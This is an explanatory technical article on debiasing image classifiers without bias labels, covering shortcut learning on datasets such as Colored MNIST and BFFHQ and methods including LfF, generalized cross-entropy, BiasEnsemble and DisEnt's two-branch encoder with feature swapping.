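# Separating intrinsic features from bias features to debias classifiers without bias labels

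## What are intrinsic features and bias features?

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cow" or "camel" for a photograph. It learns from labelled examples, and it can make mistakes when the examples of a class share a property that is irrelevant to the class. For example, cows in photographs tend to stand on grass. *Efficient Bias Mitigation Without Privileged Information* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset in which 98% of the images show cows on grass. A model that predicts "cow" whenever it detects grass would be right 98% of the time but could still miss every cow on a road. Researchers call reliance on such a cue dataset bias or shortcut learning, and attempts to remove it debiasing.

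One family of debiasing methods trains a network with two parts. One part should represent the properties that define the class, and the other the properties that merely accompany it. The network receives no labels identifying the accompanying properties.

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks*, reviewed 415 papers and found persistent confusion between two meanings of "bias". The word can mean that a model performs unevenly across groups, as when face recognition works better for men than for women, or that a model's predictions depend on an attribute that should play no role. The methods described here target this kind of dependence. Uneven performance is often a symptom of it, but can also come from having too few examples of a group.

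### The coloured digits

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. To make Colored MNIST, researchers pair each digit with one of ten colours and paint most images of the digit in that colour. Suppose zeros are usually red and sevens usually green, and 99% of the images of each digit have the usual colour. The remaining 1% get one of the other nine colours, so the training set contains a few green zeros and red sevens. The task is to name the digit.

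Shape is the intrinsic attribute here because it defines the class. Colour is the bias attribute because it is correlated with the class in the training data but does not define it. Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, with digit shape as their example of an intrinsic attribute. A red zero is a bias-aligned example, because its colour is the usual one for its class, and a green zero is a bias-conflicting example. The conflict ratio is the share of bias-conflicting examples in the training set, in this case 1%. Some papers instead give the share of bias-aligned examples, here 99%, so it is worth checking which share a table reports.

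*Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2021) tests its two-branch method, DisEnt, on the 1% version, which has 54,509 aligned digits and 491 conflicting ones. This gives a network, on average, fewer than 50 counterexamples per digit from which to learn that colour does not matter.

At a conflict ratio of zero, there are no counterexamples. Every zero is red and every red digit is a zero, so "red" and "round" describe the class equally well, and *BiasEdit* (2026) notes that it is then inherently hard to tell the two kinds of attribute apart. In an unbiased dataset with ten colours assigned at random, one digit in ten gets its usual colour by chance, so the conflict ratio is 90%, not 50%. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) gives the general rule that the aligned share of an unbiased dataset with C classes is 1/C.

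The task makes shape intrinsic and colour incidental, not anything in the images. In *Learning from Failure*, the paper that introduced the method LfF, Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020) trained networks on the same kind of data with the roles exchanged, so that colour was the class and digit was the bias attribute. Accuracy on unbiased data stayed at 99.97%, whereas it dropped sharply when the networks had to classify the digit. The researchers attributed the difference to colour being easier to learn than shape.

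### From image to prediction

A neural network for this task works in two stages. The encoder turns the image (2,352 numbers for a 28-by-28 picture with three colour channels) into a shorter list of numbers called the latent vector. A linear classifier then computes a score for each of the ten classes as a weighted sum of the vector's entries, and a final step converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

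A feature is an entry of the network's latent vector, or a combination of entries, that varies with some attribute of the input image. Intrinsic features encode the intrinsic attribute, and bias features encode the bias attribute. An ordinary network mixes the two in one vector, and its classifier uses whichever features help it classify.

Whether a feature helps depends on the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which for one example is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. With natural logarithms, a confident correct answer at p = 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, and a confident mistake at p = 0.001 has a loss of 6.9. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over the training set, with no debiasing step. Papers call this empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or the "vanilla" model.

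That average is very forgiving of a colour-reading model. Take one that ignores shape, gives probability 0.99 to the digit usually found in the colour it detects, and divides the rest evenly among the other nine digits. If all ten digits are equally common, its average loss is

0.99 × (−log 0.99) + 0.01 × (−log (0.01/9)) ≈ 0.078,

compared with log 10 ≈ 2.303 for blind guessing. Colour alone removes about 97% of the loss, which leaves shape very little to contribute.

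The figure of 0.078 is also the conditional entropy of the digit given the colour, H(y | a_b), which is the uncertainty about the class y that remains once the bias attribute a_b is known. Under Nam and colleagues' formal definition, a dataset is biased if H(y | a_b) is close to zero for some attribute other than the class, and a model can settle on a rule that classifies by that attribute. An example is aligned if this unintended rule ("red means zero") classifies it correctly, and conflicting if the rule misclassifies it.

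### What average accuracy hides

A model that uses only colour scores 99% on new data with the same colouring as its training set, but about 10% when the ten colours are assigned at random. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) compares nine training methods on a test set of 1,037 aligned and 8,963 conflicting digits. The colour-only model would score 10.4% on that whole set and 0% on the conflicting digits.

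Real networks use both colour and shape. In the 2020 experiments of Nam and colleagues, ordinary training at a 1% conflict ratio gave 50.3% accuracy on randomly coloured digits, and the 2022 comparison found 49.9%. The same architecture reached 96.4% when its training data had no colour bias. The biased network classified practically all aligned digits and 44.8% of conflicting ones correctly, which works out at 99.4% accuracy on data coloured like its training set. Anyone choosing between the two networks by average accuracy on such data would pick the biased one.

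The fault persists in larger models. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained a linear classifier on features from CLIP, a large model pretrained on images and text, without changing CLIP. They tested it on UrbanCars, a set of car images with two bias attributes, the background and an object near the car. The classifier was right 81.2% of the time overall but only 38.7% on the worst combination.

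Better measures start from groups. A group is one combination of class and bias attribute, such as "green zeros", and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) accordingly defines an example's group label as the pair of the two. Ten digits in ten colours make 100 groups, and two classes with two backgrounds make four. Three measures recur:

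- **Unbiased accuracy** is accuracy on a test set in which class and bias attribute are uncorrelated. Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, call it group-balanced accuracy and compute it as the plain mean of the accuracies in all groups, however rare a group was in training.
- **Bias-conflicting accuracy** is accuracy on the conflicting part of that test set only.
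- **Worst-group accuracy** is the lowest accuracy in any group, min over g of accuracy(g).

These three measures can differ widely for a single model, especially with two classes. Half of an unbiased test set is then aligned, so a model that uses only the bias attribute scores 50%. On BFFHQ, a set of face photographs with age as the class and gender as the bias attribute, the 2022 comparison found that ordinary training at a 0.5% conflict ratio reached 73.5% unbiased accuracy but 48.8% on conflicting faces. For this reason, the DisEnt paper reports accuracy only on conflicting faces for BFFHQ, and those scores cannot be compared with unbiased scores from elsewhere. Worst-group accuracy is the strictest of the three and the noisiest, since the group that determines it may be very small.

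### The recurring datasets

Six image datasets account for most of the results in this literature. The training-set figures below are for commonly used versions.

| Dataset | Class | Bias attribute | Training images | Conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | digit, 0 to 9 | colour of the digit | 55,000 | 0.5% to 5% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | object, ten kinds | image corruption (frost, blur, noise) | about 45,000 | 0.5% to 5% |
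| BFFHQ | young or old face | gender | 19,200 | 0.5% (96 images) |
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | about 5% |
| CelebA | blond or not blond | gender | 162,770 | smallest group 0.9% |
| BAR | action, six kinds | place | 1,941 | none by design |

In Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, the experimenters add the bias and can set its strength exactly. Waterbirds is partly synthetic, with cut-out birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. The group set-up for both Waterbirds and CelebA comes from Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. The smallest of the four training groups in Waterbirds has 56 images, according to the dataset survey in Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), *Change is Hard*.

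BFFHQ consists of real photographs, selected so that most of the women are aged 10 to 29 and most of the men 40 to 59. CelebA also contains faces, but the terms "aligned" and "conflicting" fit it less well. Its test split has only 180 blond men but 9,767 women who are not blond, so being male is strong evidence against blond hair, while being female is weak evidence either way. Because the group of blond men is so small, changing one prediction changes its accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

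BAR (biased action recognition) pairs six actions with typical places, such as climbing with a rock wall and vaulting with the sky. Crowd workers sorted the photographs into typical pairs, which became the training set, and the rest, which became the test set. Later researchers rebuilt BAR with conflict ratios of 1%, 5% and 20%. They also made 20% versions of Colored MNIST, BFFHQ and Waterbirds. Even on these versions, ordinary training did worse on conflicting images than on aligned ones, by 7 points on Colored MNIST and almost 20 on Waterbirds.

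### What "without bias labels" can mean

A bias label records which value of the bias attribute an example has, for example that a zero is green or that a bird is over water. Many earlier methods needed these labels for the training images. Others didn't, but they still required knowing what the bias was, because they used a network built for one kind of bias. ReBias, for example, trains its main model to differ from a second one that uses only small patches of the image and therefore picks up texture and colour.

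"Without bias labels" is thus an ambiguous description, and it covers at least three different conditions.

ReBias uses no bias labels in training, although its design assumes that the bias is in colour or texture. Several recent methods for models like CLIP also train without bias labels, and their papers advertise them as "annotation-free". Mertia and colleagues point out that most of these methods still need a person or a language model to name the bias attribute in words.

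LfF and DisEnt meet the stricter condition of requiring no knowledge of the type of bias. They replace bias labels with the general assumption that the bias is easier to learn than the class, and the same code runs on coloured digits and on faces. Among the papers on unwanted dependence that Li and colleagues counted, only 30 treat the bias attribute as unknown, while 246 treat it as known and labelled and 8 as known but unlabelled.

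The third condition is that a method uses no bias labels even for choosing settings. Researchers choose a method's settings, such as the learning rate and when to stop training, by performance on a validation set held out from training. If they choose by worst-group accuracy, they need bias labels for that set. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) observes that methods that infer their training labels still depend on validation labels to specify which biases to address. Few methods meet this third condition, but TAB, from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, does.

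The test set still needs bias labels under all three conditions, because computing accuracy on green zeros requires knowing which zeros are green.

### What an ideal split would satisfy

A two-branch method divides the latent vector into an intrinsic part z_i and a bias part z_b. For the coloured digits, if the division were perfect, a classifier could identify the digit from z_i alone, and would do so equally well for red zeros and green zeros. The prediction ŷ from z_i would then satisfy P(ŷ | y, b) = P(ŷ | y), where y is the digit and b is the colour.

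The bias part, z_b, should carry the colour and nothing else about the digit. In the training data, colour alone predicts the digit 99% of the time, so any vector that records colour also contains information about the class. One can still require that z_b gives no further clue to the digit once the colour is known, and that the intrinsic part, z_i, gives no clue to the colour once the digit is known. With y for the digit and b for the colour, these requirements are I(z_b ; y | b) = 0 and I(z_i ; b | y) = 0, where I(· ; · | ·) measures how much the first quantity reveals about the second once the third is known.

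Most of the training set does not help a network separate intrinsic features from bias features. In the 54,509 aligned digits, shape and colour determine each other, so a network that put colour in its intrinsic part would fit those images as well as one that put shape there. Only the 491 conflicting digits distinguish the right division from the wrong one, and no label marks them.

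## How can a network find the bias when nobody has labelled it?

No label marks the 491 conflicting digits, so a debiasing method has to identify them indirectly. LfF and DisEnt train one network to rely on colour as heavily as possible, and treat the training examples it gets wrong as probably conflicting. They train a second network, called the main model here, with extra weight on those examples. In DisEnt, the first network is the bias branch and the main model is the intrinsic branch.

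The difficulty is making a network rely on colour without giving it colour labels. Most methods in this family assume that ordinary training largely achieves this, because a network learns a harmful bias earlier than it learns the intrinsic attribute.

### What networks learn first

The main evidence comes from experiments in which Nam and colleagues (2020) swapped the roles of digit and colour. They made the same kind of swap on Corrupted CIFAR-10, again at a conflict ratio of 1%. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test data.

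| Class | Bias attribute | After biased training data | After unbiased training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| digit | colour | 50.3% | 96.4% |
| colour | digit | 99.97% | 100% |
| object | corruption | 22.7% | 80.0% |
| corruption | object | 98.3% | 99.6% |

The correlation is equally strong in both directions, so its strength cannot explain why one arrangement badly harms the classifier and the other barely affects it. Nam and colleagues call a bias malignant if it lowers accuracy on unbiased data and benign if it does not.

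Their explanation that malignant biases are easier to learn is nearly circular on its own, because the main sign that colour is easier than shape is that networks use it. The loss during training gives more direct evidence. With a malignant bias, the loss on aligned examples soon fell to nearly zero, while the loss on conflicting examples first rose and only later began to fall. So for a while the network got worse at green zeros, as one would expect if it was learning that green means seven. With a benign bias, the two loss curves were almost the same.

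The same researchers varied how conspicuous the bias was. As the corruptions became more severe, the accuracy of ordinary training on unbiased images fell from 35.4% to 22.7%. This fits the explanation, but severe corruption also makes the object's class harder to recognise. Varying the noise in the digits' colours made almost no difference.

Medical images show a similar reversal. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification*, combined 5,000 pneumonia X-rays from one collection with 5,000 healthy ones from another, then added 500 healthy X-rays from the first and 500 pneumonia X-rays from the second. When a network was trained to detect pneumonia, it quickly learned to recognise the collection, but a network trained to name the collection showed almost no sign of using the patient's health.

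With only 50 images of each opposite combination added, ordinary training reached an AUC of 99.0% on aligned images and 4.9% on conflicting ones. AUC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen pneumonia image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. At 4.9%, the model ranked nearly every conflicting pair the wrong way round, as it would if it were detecting which collection each image came from.

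An easy cue can even displace a harder one completely. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), each training image joined an MNIST digit to a CIFAR photograph, and either half could predict the class. The networks used only the digit, and changing the photograph had no effect on their predictions, even though the photographs alone were enough to reach 95.4% accuracy. When the researchers removed the simplest feature from their datasets, networks did learn the more complex ones, so they had not ignored those features for lack of capacity.

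There is also some theory. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, analyse a simplified two-class model in which each input has an intrinsic part of strength β_c and a bias part of strength β_s. If α is the aligned share of the training set, their condition for the network to learn the bias first is

β_s (2α − 1) > β_c.

The factor 2α − 1 is the aligned share minus the conflicting share. When 99% of examples are aligned, the factor is 0.98, so the bias needs to be only slightly stronger than the intrinsic part. At 75%, the bias must be more than twice as strong, and at 50% no strength is enough. When the condition holds, there is a period early in training when the expected loss is below log 2 (the loss from guessing with 50% confidence) for every aligned example and above log 2 for every conflicting one. A threshold at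 log 2 would then separate the two groups perfectly. The theorem guarantees that this period exists but not that it lasts long, and the proof uses an approximation that treats training as nearly linear.

Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a real network on Waterbirds, testing it on whole images, birds cut out of their backgrounds, and backgrounds alone. For landbirds on land, the network's response to the background settled much faster than its response to the bird.

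Recent work still relies on this assumption. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) restates it in terms of strength, saying that networks rely more on strong features, whether intrinsic or bias, so a model becomes biased only when the bias features are stronger. *Bias In, Bias Out?* trains a network on CelebA for just one epoch (one pass through the data) and uses its predictions as pseudo-labels. The assumption does not cover every bias, but those it leaves out are largely benign.

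### Generalized cross-entropy

An ordinary network is most biased early in training and becomes less so as it learns the conflicting examples. LfF tries to keep its biased model biased with generalized cross-entropy (GCE), a loss that other researchers had designed for datasets with wrong labels. If p is the probability the model gives to the correct class, the loss is

L_GCE = (1 − p^q) / q,

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss approaches ordinary cross-entropy, −log p. At q = 1 it is simply 1 − p.

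What matters for training is the gradient, which determines how each example changes the network's parameters θ. Differentiating the two losses gives

∂L_GCE/∂θ = −p^(q−1) · ∂p/∂θ

∂L_CE/∂θ = −p^(−1) · ∂p/∂θ.

The first is the second multiplied by p^q, so

∂L_GCE/∂θ = p^q · ∂L_CE/∂θ.

GCE therefore acts like cross-entropy with a weight of p^q on each example. Nam and colleagues set q to 0.7, a value they took from the paper on wrong labels. An example the model predicts well, with p = 0.9, then gets a weight of 0.93, while one with p = 0.1 gets 0.20. Once a model starts to rely on colour, red zeros get almost full weight and green zeros get little.

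At the start of training, a ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1, so all examples get the same weight and GCE cannot yet favour the bias. GCE strengthens whatever the network learns first, so it works only if the network learns the bias first. If shape were easier to learn than colour, GCE would produce a network that relied on shape.

Fazla and Hashemi use a different method to get a similar effect. After each epoch, they give every example the weight exp(−loss / median loss), so an example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37 and one with five times that loss gets less than 0.01.

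### From mistakes to weights

LfF trains its biased model and its main model side by side on the same batches. The biased model uses GCE. The main model uses cross-entropy, with each example x multiplied by its relative difficulty weight:

W(x) = L_CE(biased model) / [L_CE(biased model) + L_CE(main model)].

If the biased model gives a green zero a probability of 0.02 for "zero" and the main model gives it 0.40, the losses are 3.91 and 0.92, so the weight is 3.91 / (3.91 + 0.92), or about 0.81. For a red zero with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.70, the losses are 0.020 and 0.357, and the weight is about 0.05.

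If all examples resembled these two, a conflict ratio of 1% would give the conflicting examples about 13% of the total weight. The weight of the green zero also rises as the main model learns it. If the main model gave the correct label a probability of 0.95, the weight would be 0.99, so an example keeps a high weight even after the main model has learned it well. To keep the weights from fluctuating too much, LfF computes them from a moving average of the losses.

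In the 2020 experiments, LfF raised unbiased accuracy on coloured digits from 50.3% to 74.0% at a conflict ratio of 1%, and from 35.3% to 63.4% at 0.5%. On CelebA, accuracy on conflicting faces rose from 52.5% to 81.2%. GCE was essential to the result on digits. When the biased model was trained with ordinary cross-entropy instead, the main model reached only 49.9%, no better than without debiasing.

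LfF had mixed results in later tests. In the 2022 study, it raised the mean of aligned and conflicting AUC from 52.0% to 70.9% on the most biased set of chest X-rays. On a second set, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and gender was a milder bias, LfF did about as well as ordinary training. In Lee and colleagues' comparison of nine training methods, LfF did worse than ordinary training on BFFHQ at a 5% conflict ratio, scoring 69.4% on conflicting faces while ordinary training scored 80.3%.

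One possible reason is that weighting can give conflicting examples too much influence. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2024) points out that with two classes, the conflicting examples also contain a perfect shortcut. If the aligned rule is "female means young", every conflicting face fits "male means young", and a main model that learned only from those faces could adopt the reversed rule. The paper's method also trains the main model to agree with the biased model wherever the biased model is right, so that aligned examples keep their influence.

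The X-ray results show that this is hard to detect. With the milder data-source bias, LfF scored 87.5% on conflicting images and only 68.6% on aligned ones. A reversed rule could explain this gap, but a method that used the true bias labels had almost the same gap, so the aligned images may simply have been harder without the shortcut.

### Why the biased model also learns the class

Ideally, a biased model would use only the bias to predict the class. But its training set also contains correctly labelled examples that conflict with the bias, and from these it learns intrinsic features of the class.

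GCE reduces the influence of conflicting images on training but doesn't remove it. Under cross-entropy, an example pushes up the score of its correct class with strength 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. Under GCE, the strength is p^q (1 − p). If there are 99 aligned images with p = 0.98 for every conflicting image with p = 0.02, the conflicting image supplies about a third of the total push under cross-entropy, but only about 3% under GCE with q = 0.7.

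That share grows as training goes on. Once p reaches 0.999 on the aligned images, their gradients are almost zero, and the conflicting image contributes nearly 40% of the total gradient even under GCE. The network cannot classify a green zero correctly by colour, so it must either learn shape or memorise the image.

Both make the example harder to find. If the probability the biased model gives the green zero from the earlier example rose from 0.02 to 0.90, the relative difficulty weight would fall from 0.81 to 0.10. The method would then give little weight to the kind of image it was meant to emphasise.

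Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization*, tested how well an ordinary network's mistakes identify the images that conflict with the bias. They trained on data in which 5% of images were conflicting, then checked which training images the network still got wrong. It misclassified 19.8% of the conflicting images in Colored MNIST but only 0.06% in Corrupted CIFAR-10, where it had fitted practically all of them.

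Stopping training early can keep a biased network from memorising the examples that conflict with the bias, but someone has to decide when to stop. Just Train Twice (JTT), a 2021 method that retrains with extra copies of the first network's mistakes, chooses the stopping point using a validation set with bias labels. According to *Diffusing DeBias* (Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues, 2025), biased models can memorise conflicting examples within very few epochs, and the best way to train these models remains unsettled, even with GCE or groups of biased models.

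### BiasEnsemble

Lee, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, tested how much this contamination harms debiasing. On both coloured digits and BFFHQ, they compared LfF using the usual GCE-trained biased model with LfF using a biased model trained on the true bias labels. The GCE model did better on unbiased test data, which is a fault in a model meant to rely on the bias. It also produced a smaller difference in weight between conflicting and aligned examples, and the main model was less accurate.

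A further experiment used knowledge of the bias to remove conflicting examples from the biased model's training set, while the main model still trained on everything. Removing 80% of the conflicting examples raised the main model's accuracy from 58.5% to 81.6% on digits and from 62.1% to 79.4% on BFFHQ. Also removing 80% of the aligned examples lowered accuracy to 63.2% and 69.1%. The biased model's training set therefore needs to contain many aligned examples and few conflicting ones.

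BiasEnsemble tries to do this filtering without labels. A single biased model was an unreliable filter, and to find out why, the researchers examined which parts of the face most influenced its predictions. On BFFHQ, one model's most influential area covered 98% of the lips and 4% of the hair. The area for another model, with the same architecture but different random starting values, covered 18% of the lips and 74% of the eyebrows. Lee and colleagues conclude that each model picks up different signs of gender, such as make-up or hairstyle. These results show that the models rely on different parts of the face, but not whether they use those parts to detect gender or age.

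The method therefore takes a vote:

1. Train five biased models with GCE from different random starting values, for 1,000 steps each. The main training takes 50,000.
2. Let each model mark an example as conflicting if it gives the correct class a probability below 0.99.
3. Discard the examples that at least three of the five models mark.
4. Train a new biased model on the remaining examples, and use it to compute the relative difficulty weights for the whole training set.

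The discarded examples are still available to the main model, where they are useful. The next table shows the results and what the filter kept at a conflict ratio of 1%. In Dogs & Cats, the class is the animal and the bias attribute is fur colour. Accuracy is measured on unbiased data for Colored MNIST and on conflicting images only for the other three datasets.

| Dataset | LfF | LfF with BiasEnsemble | Aligned examples kept | Conflicting examples kept |
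|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 76.8% | 81.2% | 99.96% | 1.4% |
| BFFHQ | 69.2% | 75.1% | 92.2% | 24.4% |
| Dogs & Cats | 71.7% | 81.5% | 88.6% | 9.5% |
| BAR | 70.2% | 73.4% | 98.4% | 51.4% |

On coloured digits, the filter removed all but about 7 of the 491 conflicting images. It was much less accurate on BFFHQ, where it removed about 145 of the 192 conflicting faces but also nearly 1,500 aligned ones. That loss matters little to the biased model, because more than 17,000 aligned faces remain. But the discarded faces would make a very poor list of conflicting examples, since roughly nine in ten of them are aligned.

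A stricter version of the vote kept only 2.3% of the conflicting faces, but also only 57.5% of the aligned ones, and the main model's accuracy dropped to 70.0%. Averaging five biased models without discarding any images gave 66.7% accuracy on coloured digits, ten points below LfF with a single biased model, because each of the five still learned from the conflicting images.

Training with GCE alone produces an almost purely biased model on the toy digits but not on faces, so photographs leave more room for improvement. On the unbiased digits, a model that used only colour would score about 10%, and LfF's biased model, trained with GCE alone, scored 15.0%. On the conflicting faces of BFFHQ, a model that used only gender would score 0%. LfF's biased model scored 55.8%, and BiasEnsemble lowered this to 38.0%.

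The gains may be overstated, because Lee and colleagues reported each method's best test accuracy during training. A user without a labelled test set could not tell when that peak occurred. The later comparison of nine methods instead used validation data to choose the stopping point, though that data still needed bias labels. In that comparison, BiasEnsemble reached 63.1% on BFFHQ's conflicting faces and LfF reached 60.7%, a gain of 2.4 points compared with 5.8 in the original paper.

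### Smaller networks and synthetic images

If a biased model fails by learning too much, a less capable network may work better in its place. In the comparison of nine methods, Lee and colleagues tested this on BFFHQ at a 1% conflict ratio. They kept LfF's main model, an 18-layer network called ResNet18, and replaced only the biased model.

A ResNet18 main model reached 60.7% accuracy on conflicting faces when the biased model was also a ResNet18, 66.6% when it was a simple three-layer network, and 64.4% when it was a network with four convolutional layers. The three-layer network was right about 57% of the conflicting validation faces, while ResNet18 was right about 74%, so the smaller network had learned less about age. It also took less computation to train.

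This result comes from one dataset, with five runs per network and a standard deviation of two to three points. It adds the assumption that a small network can detect the bias. That seems safe for colour and plausible for gender in aligned portraits, but a small network would miss a bias that only a large one can recognise.

Park and colleagues restrict the features instead of the network. They add a term to the loss that rewards correlation between the entries of the latent vector. As the entries become more correlated, the vector can hold less independent information, and in their tests it lost the intrinsic attribute. On Colored MNIST, the network trained with this term misclassified 95.9% of the conflicting training images, compared with 19.8% for the ordinary network. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, the share rose from 0.06% to 51.4%.

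Ciranni and colleagues go further and train the biased model only on synthetic images. They first train a diffusion model, a type of image generator, on the biased dataset. Because nearly all the images of a class share the usual bias attribute, the generator mostly produces aligned images. They train the biased model on 1,000 generated images per class, then freeze it and use it in LfF's weighting. On BFFHQ with a 0.5% conflict ratio, this gave 70.9% accuracy on conflicting faces, against 63.0% for standard LfF. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 91.6% against 78.0%. Training the BFFHQ generator takes about 14 hours on a single graphics processor, and image quality may suffer when the dataset is small.

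The biased model in these experiments was a 121-layer pretrained network, far larger than the ones that worked best in the BFFHQ comparison. Its training data contained almost no conflicting examples, which suggests that a large network is a poor biased model mainly when it has such examples to memorise.

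## How does a two-branch encoder separate the two kinds of feature?

BiasEnsemble and the other refinements of LfF help identify the training images that conflict with the bias, but they don't add more of them. On Colored MNIST at a conflict ratio of 1%, the main model still has to learn to recognise a zero in any colour from about 50 zeros in unusual colours, however much weight each one gets. DisEnt, a 2021 method by Lee and colleagues, addresses this shortage by training one encoder for shape and one for colour, then pairing the shape of one image with the colour of another. The thousands of aligned images can then supply conflicting combinations of shape and colour.

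### Why extra weight is not enough

The DisEnt paper opens with an experiment that used the true bias labels to control what a network trained on. Every batch had 256 images, of which either 2 or 128 were conflicting. The conflicting images came from either a narrow pool, the 491 conflicting digits in the training set with a 1% conflict ratio, or a varied pool, the 2,449 in the 5% set. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images, averaged over three runs.

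| Conflicting images per batch | Pool | Colored MNIST | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | narrow | 49.9% | 24.0% |
| 128 | narrow | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 2 | varied | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 128 | varied | 83.8% | 47.0% |

Each conflicting digit recurs about every four batches when 128 images per batch come from the narrow pool, but only about once in 1,200 batches when 2 per batch come from the varied pool. The network trained on a few varied images per batch still did better, by 10.8 points on digits and 3.6 on objects. Lee and colleagues conclude that a network shown the same few images repeatedly memorises them. If none of the unusually coloured zeros is slanted or scribbled, the training images give no evidence, independent of colour, that such shapes are zeros.

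The result on digits is noisy, with a standard deviation of 6 points across the runs with 2 varied images per batch. The gap on objects is smaller but much steadier. Increasing the number of images from 2 to 128 per batch also added 17 points on digits, even with the narrow pool.

The training set contains a limited number of conflicting images, so a user can't switch to a more varied pool of them. It also contains 54,509 aligned digits, which vary widely in slant and handwriting but always appear in their usual colour. To use these varied shapes, a method has to extract the shape from each image without the colour.

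### Two encoders and two classifiers

DisEnt sends every image x through two encoders with the same architecture. The intrinsic encoder E_i produces the vector z_i, and the bias encoder E_b produces z_b. For digits, each encoder is a network with three hidden layers and each vector has 16 entries. For photographs, each encoder is a ResNet18 and each vector has 512 entries. Before training, the encoders differ only in their random initial weights, so their names describe what each should learn to encode.

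The method joins the two vectors end to end into z = [z_i ; z_b]. Two linear classifiers, C_i and C_b, both take this whole vector as input and both try to predict the class. The score that C_i gives to class k is

s_k = u_k · z_i + v_k · z_b + c_k,

where u_k and v_k are lists of learned weights and c_k is a learned constant. C_b has the same form with its own weights.

The intrinsic classifier C_i receives the colour vector as well as z_i because a later step swaps colour vectors between images. If C_i took only z_i, a swap would leave its input unchanged, so C_i could learn nothing from the swap.

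### The losses for the two branches

The first training objective combines the parts of LfF in a single network:

L_dis = W(z) · CE(C_i(z), y) + λ_dis · GCE(C_b(z), y).

Here y is the class label, CE is cross-entropy, λ_dis is a hyperparameter, and W(z) is the relative difficulty weight, computed with C_b as the biased model and C_i as the main one. Both classifiers are trained on the same label, the digit. The bias branch learns colour only because colour is the easiest way to predict the digit, and GCE then strengthens its reliance on colour.

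The loss alone does not say which encoder should change to reduce which term. Because both classifiers take the whole vector, ordinary training would let each term adjust both encoders. DisEnt prevents this by blocking gradients. If stop(·) passes a vector on unchanged but lets no gradient back through it, the two classifiers receive

C_i: [z_i ; stop(z_b)]

C_b: [stop(z_i) ; z_b].

The weighted cross-entropy therefore trains only E_i and C_i, and the GCE term trains only E_b and C_b.

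Lee and colleagues say that the blocking is meant to make each classifier rely mainly on its own encoder's vector. Blocking alone cannot do this, because it restricts only the encoders. C_i still learns the weights v_k that it applies to z_b. If z_b reliably records colour, it predicts the digit correctly for 99% of the training images, so training strongly favours weights that use it.

### What each part prevents

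Without gradient blocking, the intrinsic classifier's loss would also train the bias encoder to record shape, because shape helps C_i classify the conflicting images. The GCE term would likewise train the intrinsic encoder to record colour. The two encoders would then behave like one larger encoder whose output had been split arbitrarily in two.

If ordinary cross-entropy replaced GCE, the two encoders would still be separate, but the bias branch would learn more of the green zeros, as LfF's biased model did. The intrinsic branch would then lose the signal that identifies which images matter.

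Removing the weight W(z) instead would make the intrinsic branch train normally on the biased data. Like most networks, it would learn colour first, and both vectors would end up encoding colour.

The DisEnt paper does not test these removals separately, but a later adaptation does. *General Debiasing for Multimodal Sentiment Analysis* (Sun, Jing and colleagues, 2023) applies the same design to video clips to predict how positive or negative a speaker is, on a scale from −3 to 3. Its method, GEAR, has one pair of encoders for text, one for sound and one for picture.

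GCE needs the probability of the correct class, and a model that predicts a number has no such probability. Sun and colleagues therefore designed a counterpart based on the absolute error d, the distance between prediction and label. Its gradient is the gradient of the ordinary absolute error multiplied by

2 / (1 + e^d).

This factor is close to 1 for a nearly exact prediction, 0.54 for an error of one point and 0.24 for an error of two. As with GCE, the biased encoders learn mostly from the examples they already predict well.

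The next table shows how accurately the model tells clips with positive sentiment from negative ones after removing one of its components at a time. The researchers balanced the test clips so that particular words, sounds and visual features were about equally common in positive and negative clips. MOSEI and MOSI are collections of YouTube clips.

| Version of GEAR | MOSEI | MOSI |
|---|---|---|
| complete | 81.2% | 82.1% |
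| no reweighting of examples | 78.8% | 81.4% |
| ordinary loss for the biased encoders | 79.9% | 80.1% |
| no feature swapping | 80.3% | 81.5% |

Removing any of the tested components lowered accuracy on both datasets. On MOSEI, reweighting mattered most and swapping least. On MOSI, the bias-amplifying loss mattered most, and swapping and reweighting had similar, smaller effects. The differences are small, and MOSI has only 2,199 clips, so 0.6 points is only a few clips. None of the versions removed the gradient blocking, so only the reasoning above supports it.

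### Feature swapping

Once the two vectors hold different information, DisEnt can recombine them. It shuffles the bias vectors within each batch at random and leaves the intrinsic vectors where they are. Each image then has a swapped vector

z_swap = [z_i ; z̃_b],

where z̃_b is the bias vector of some other image in the batch.

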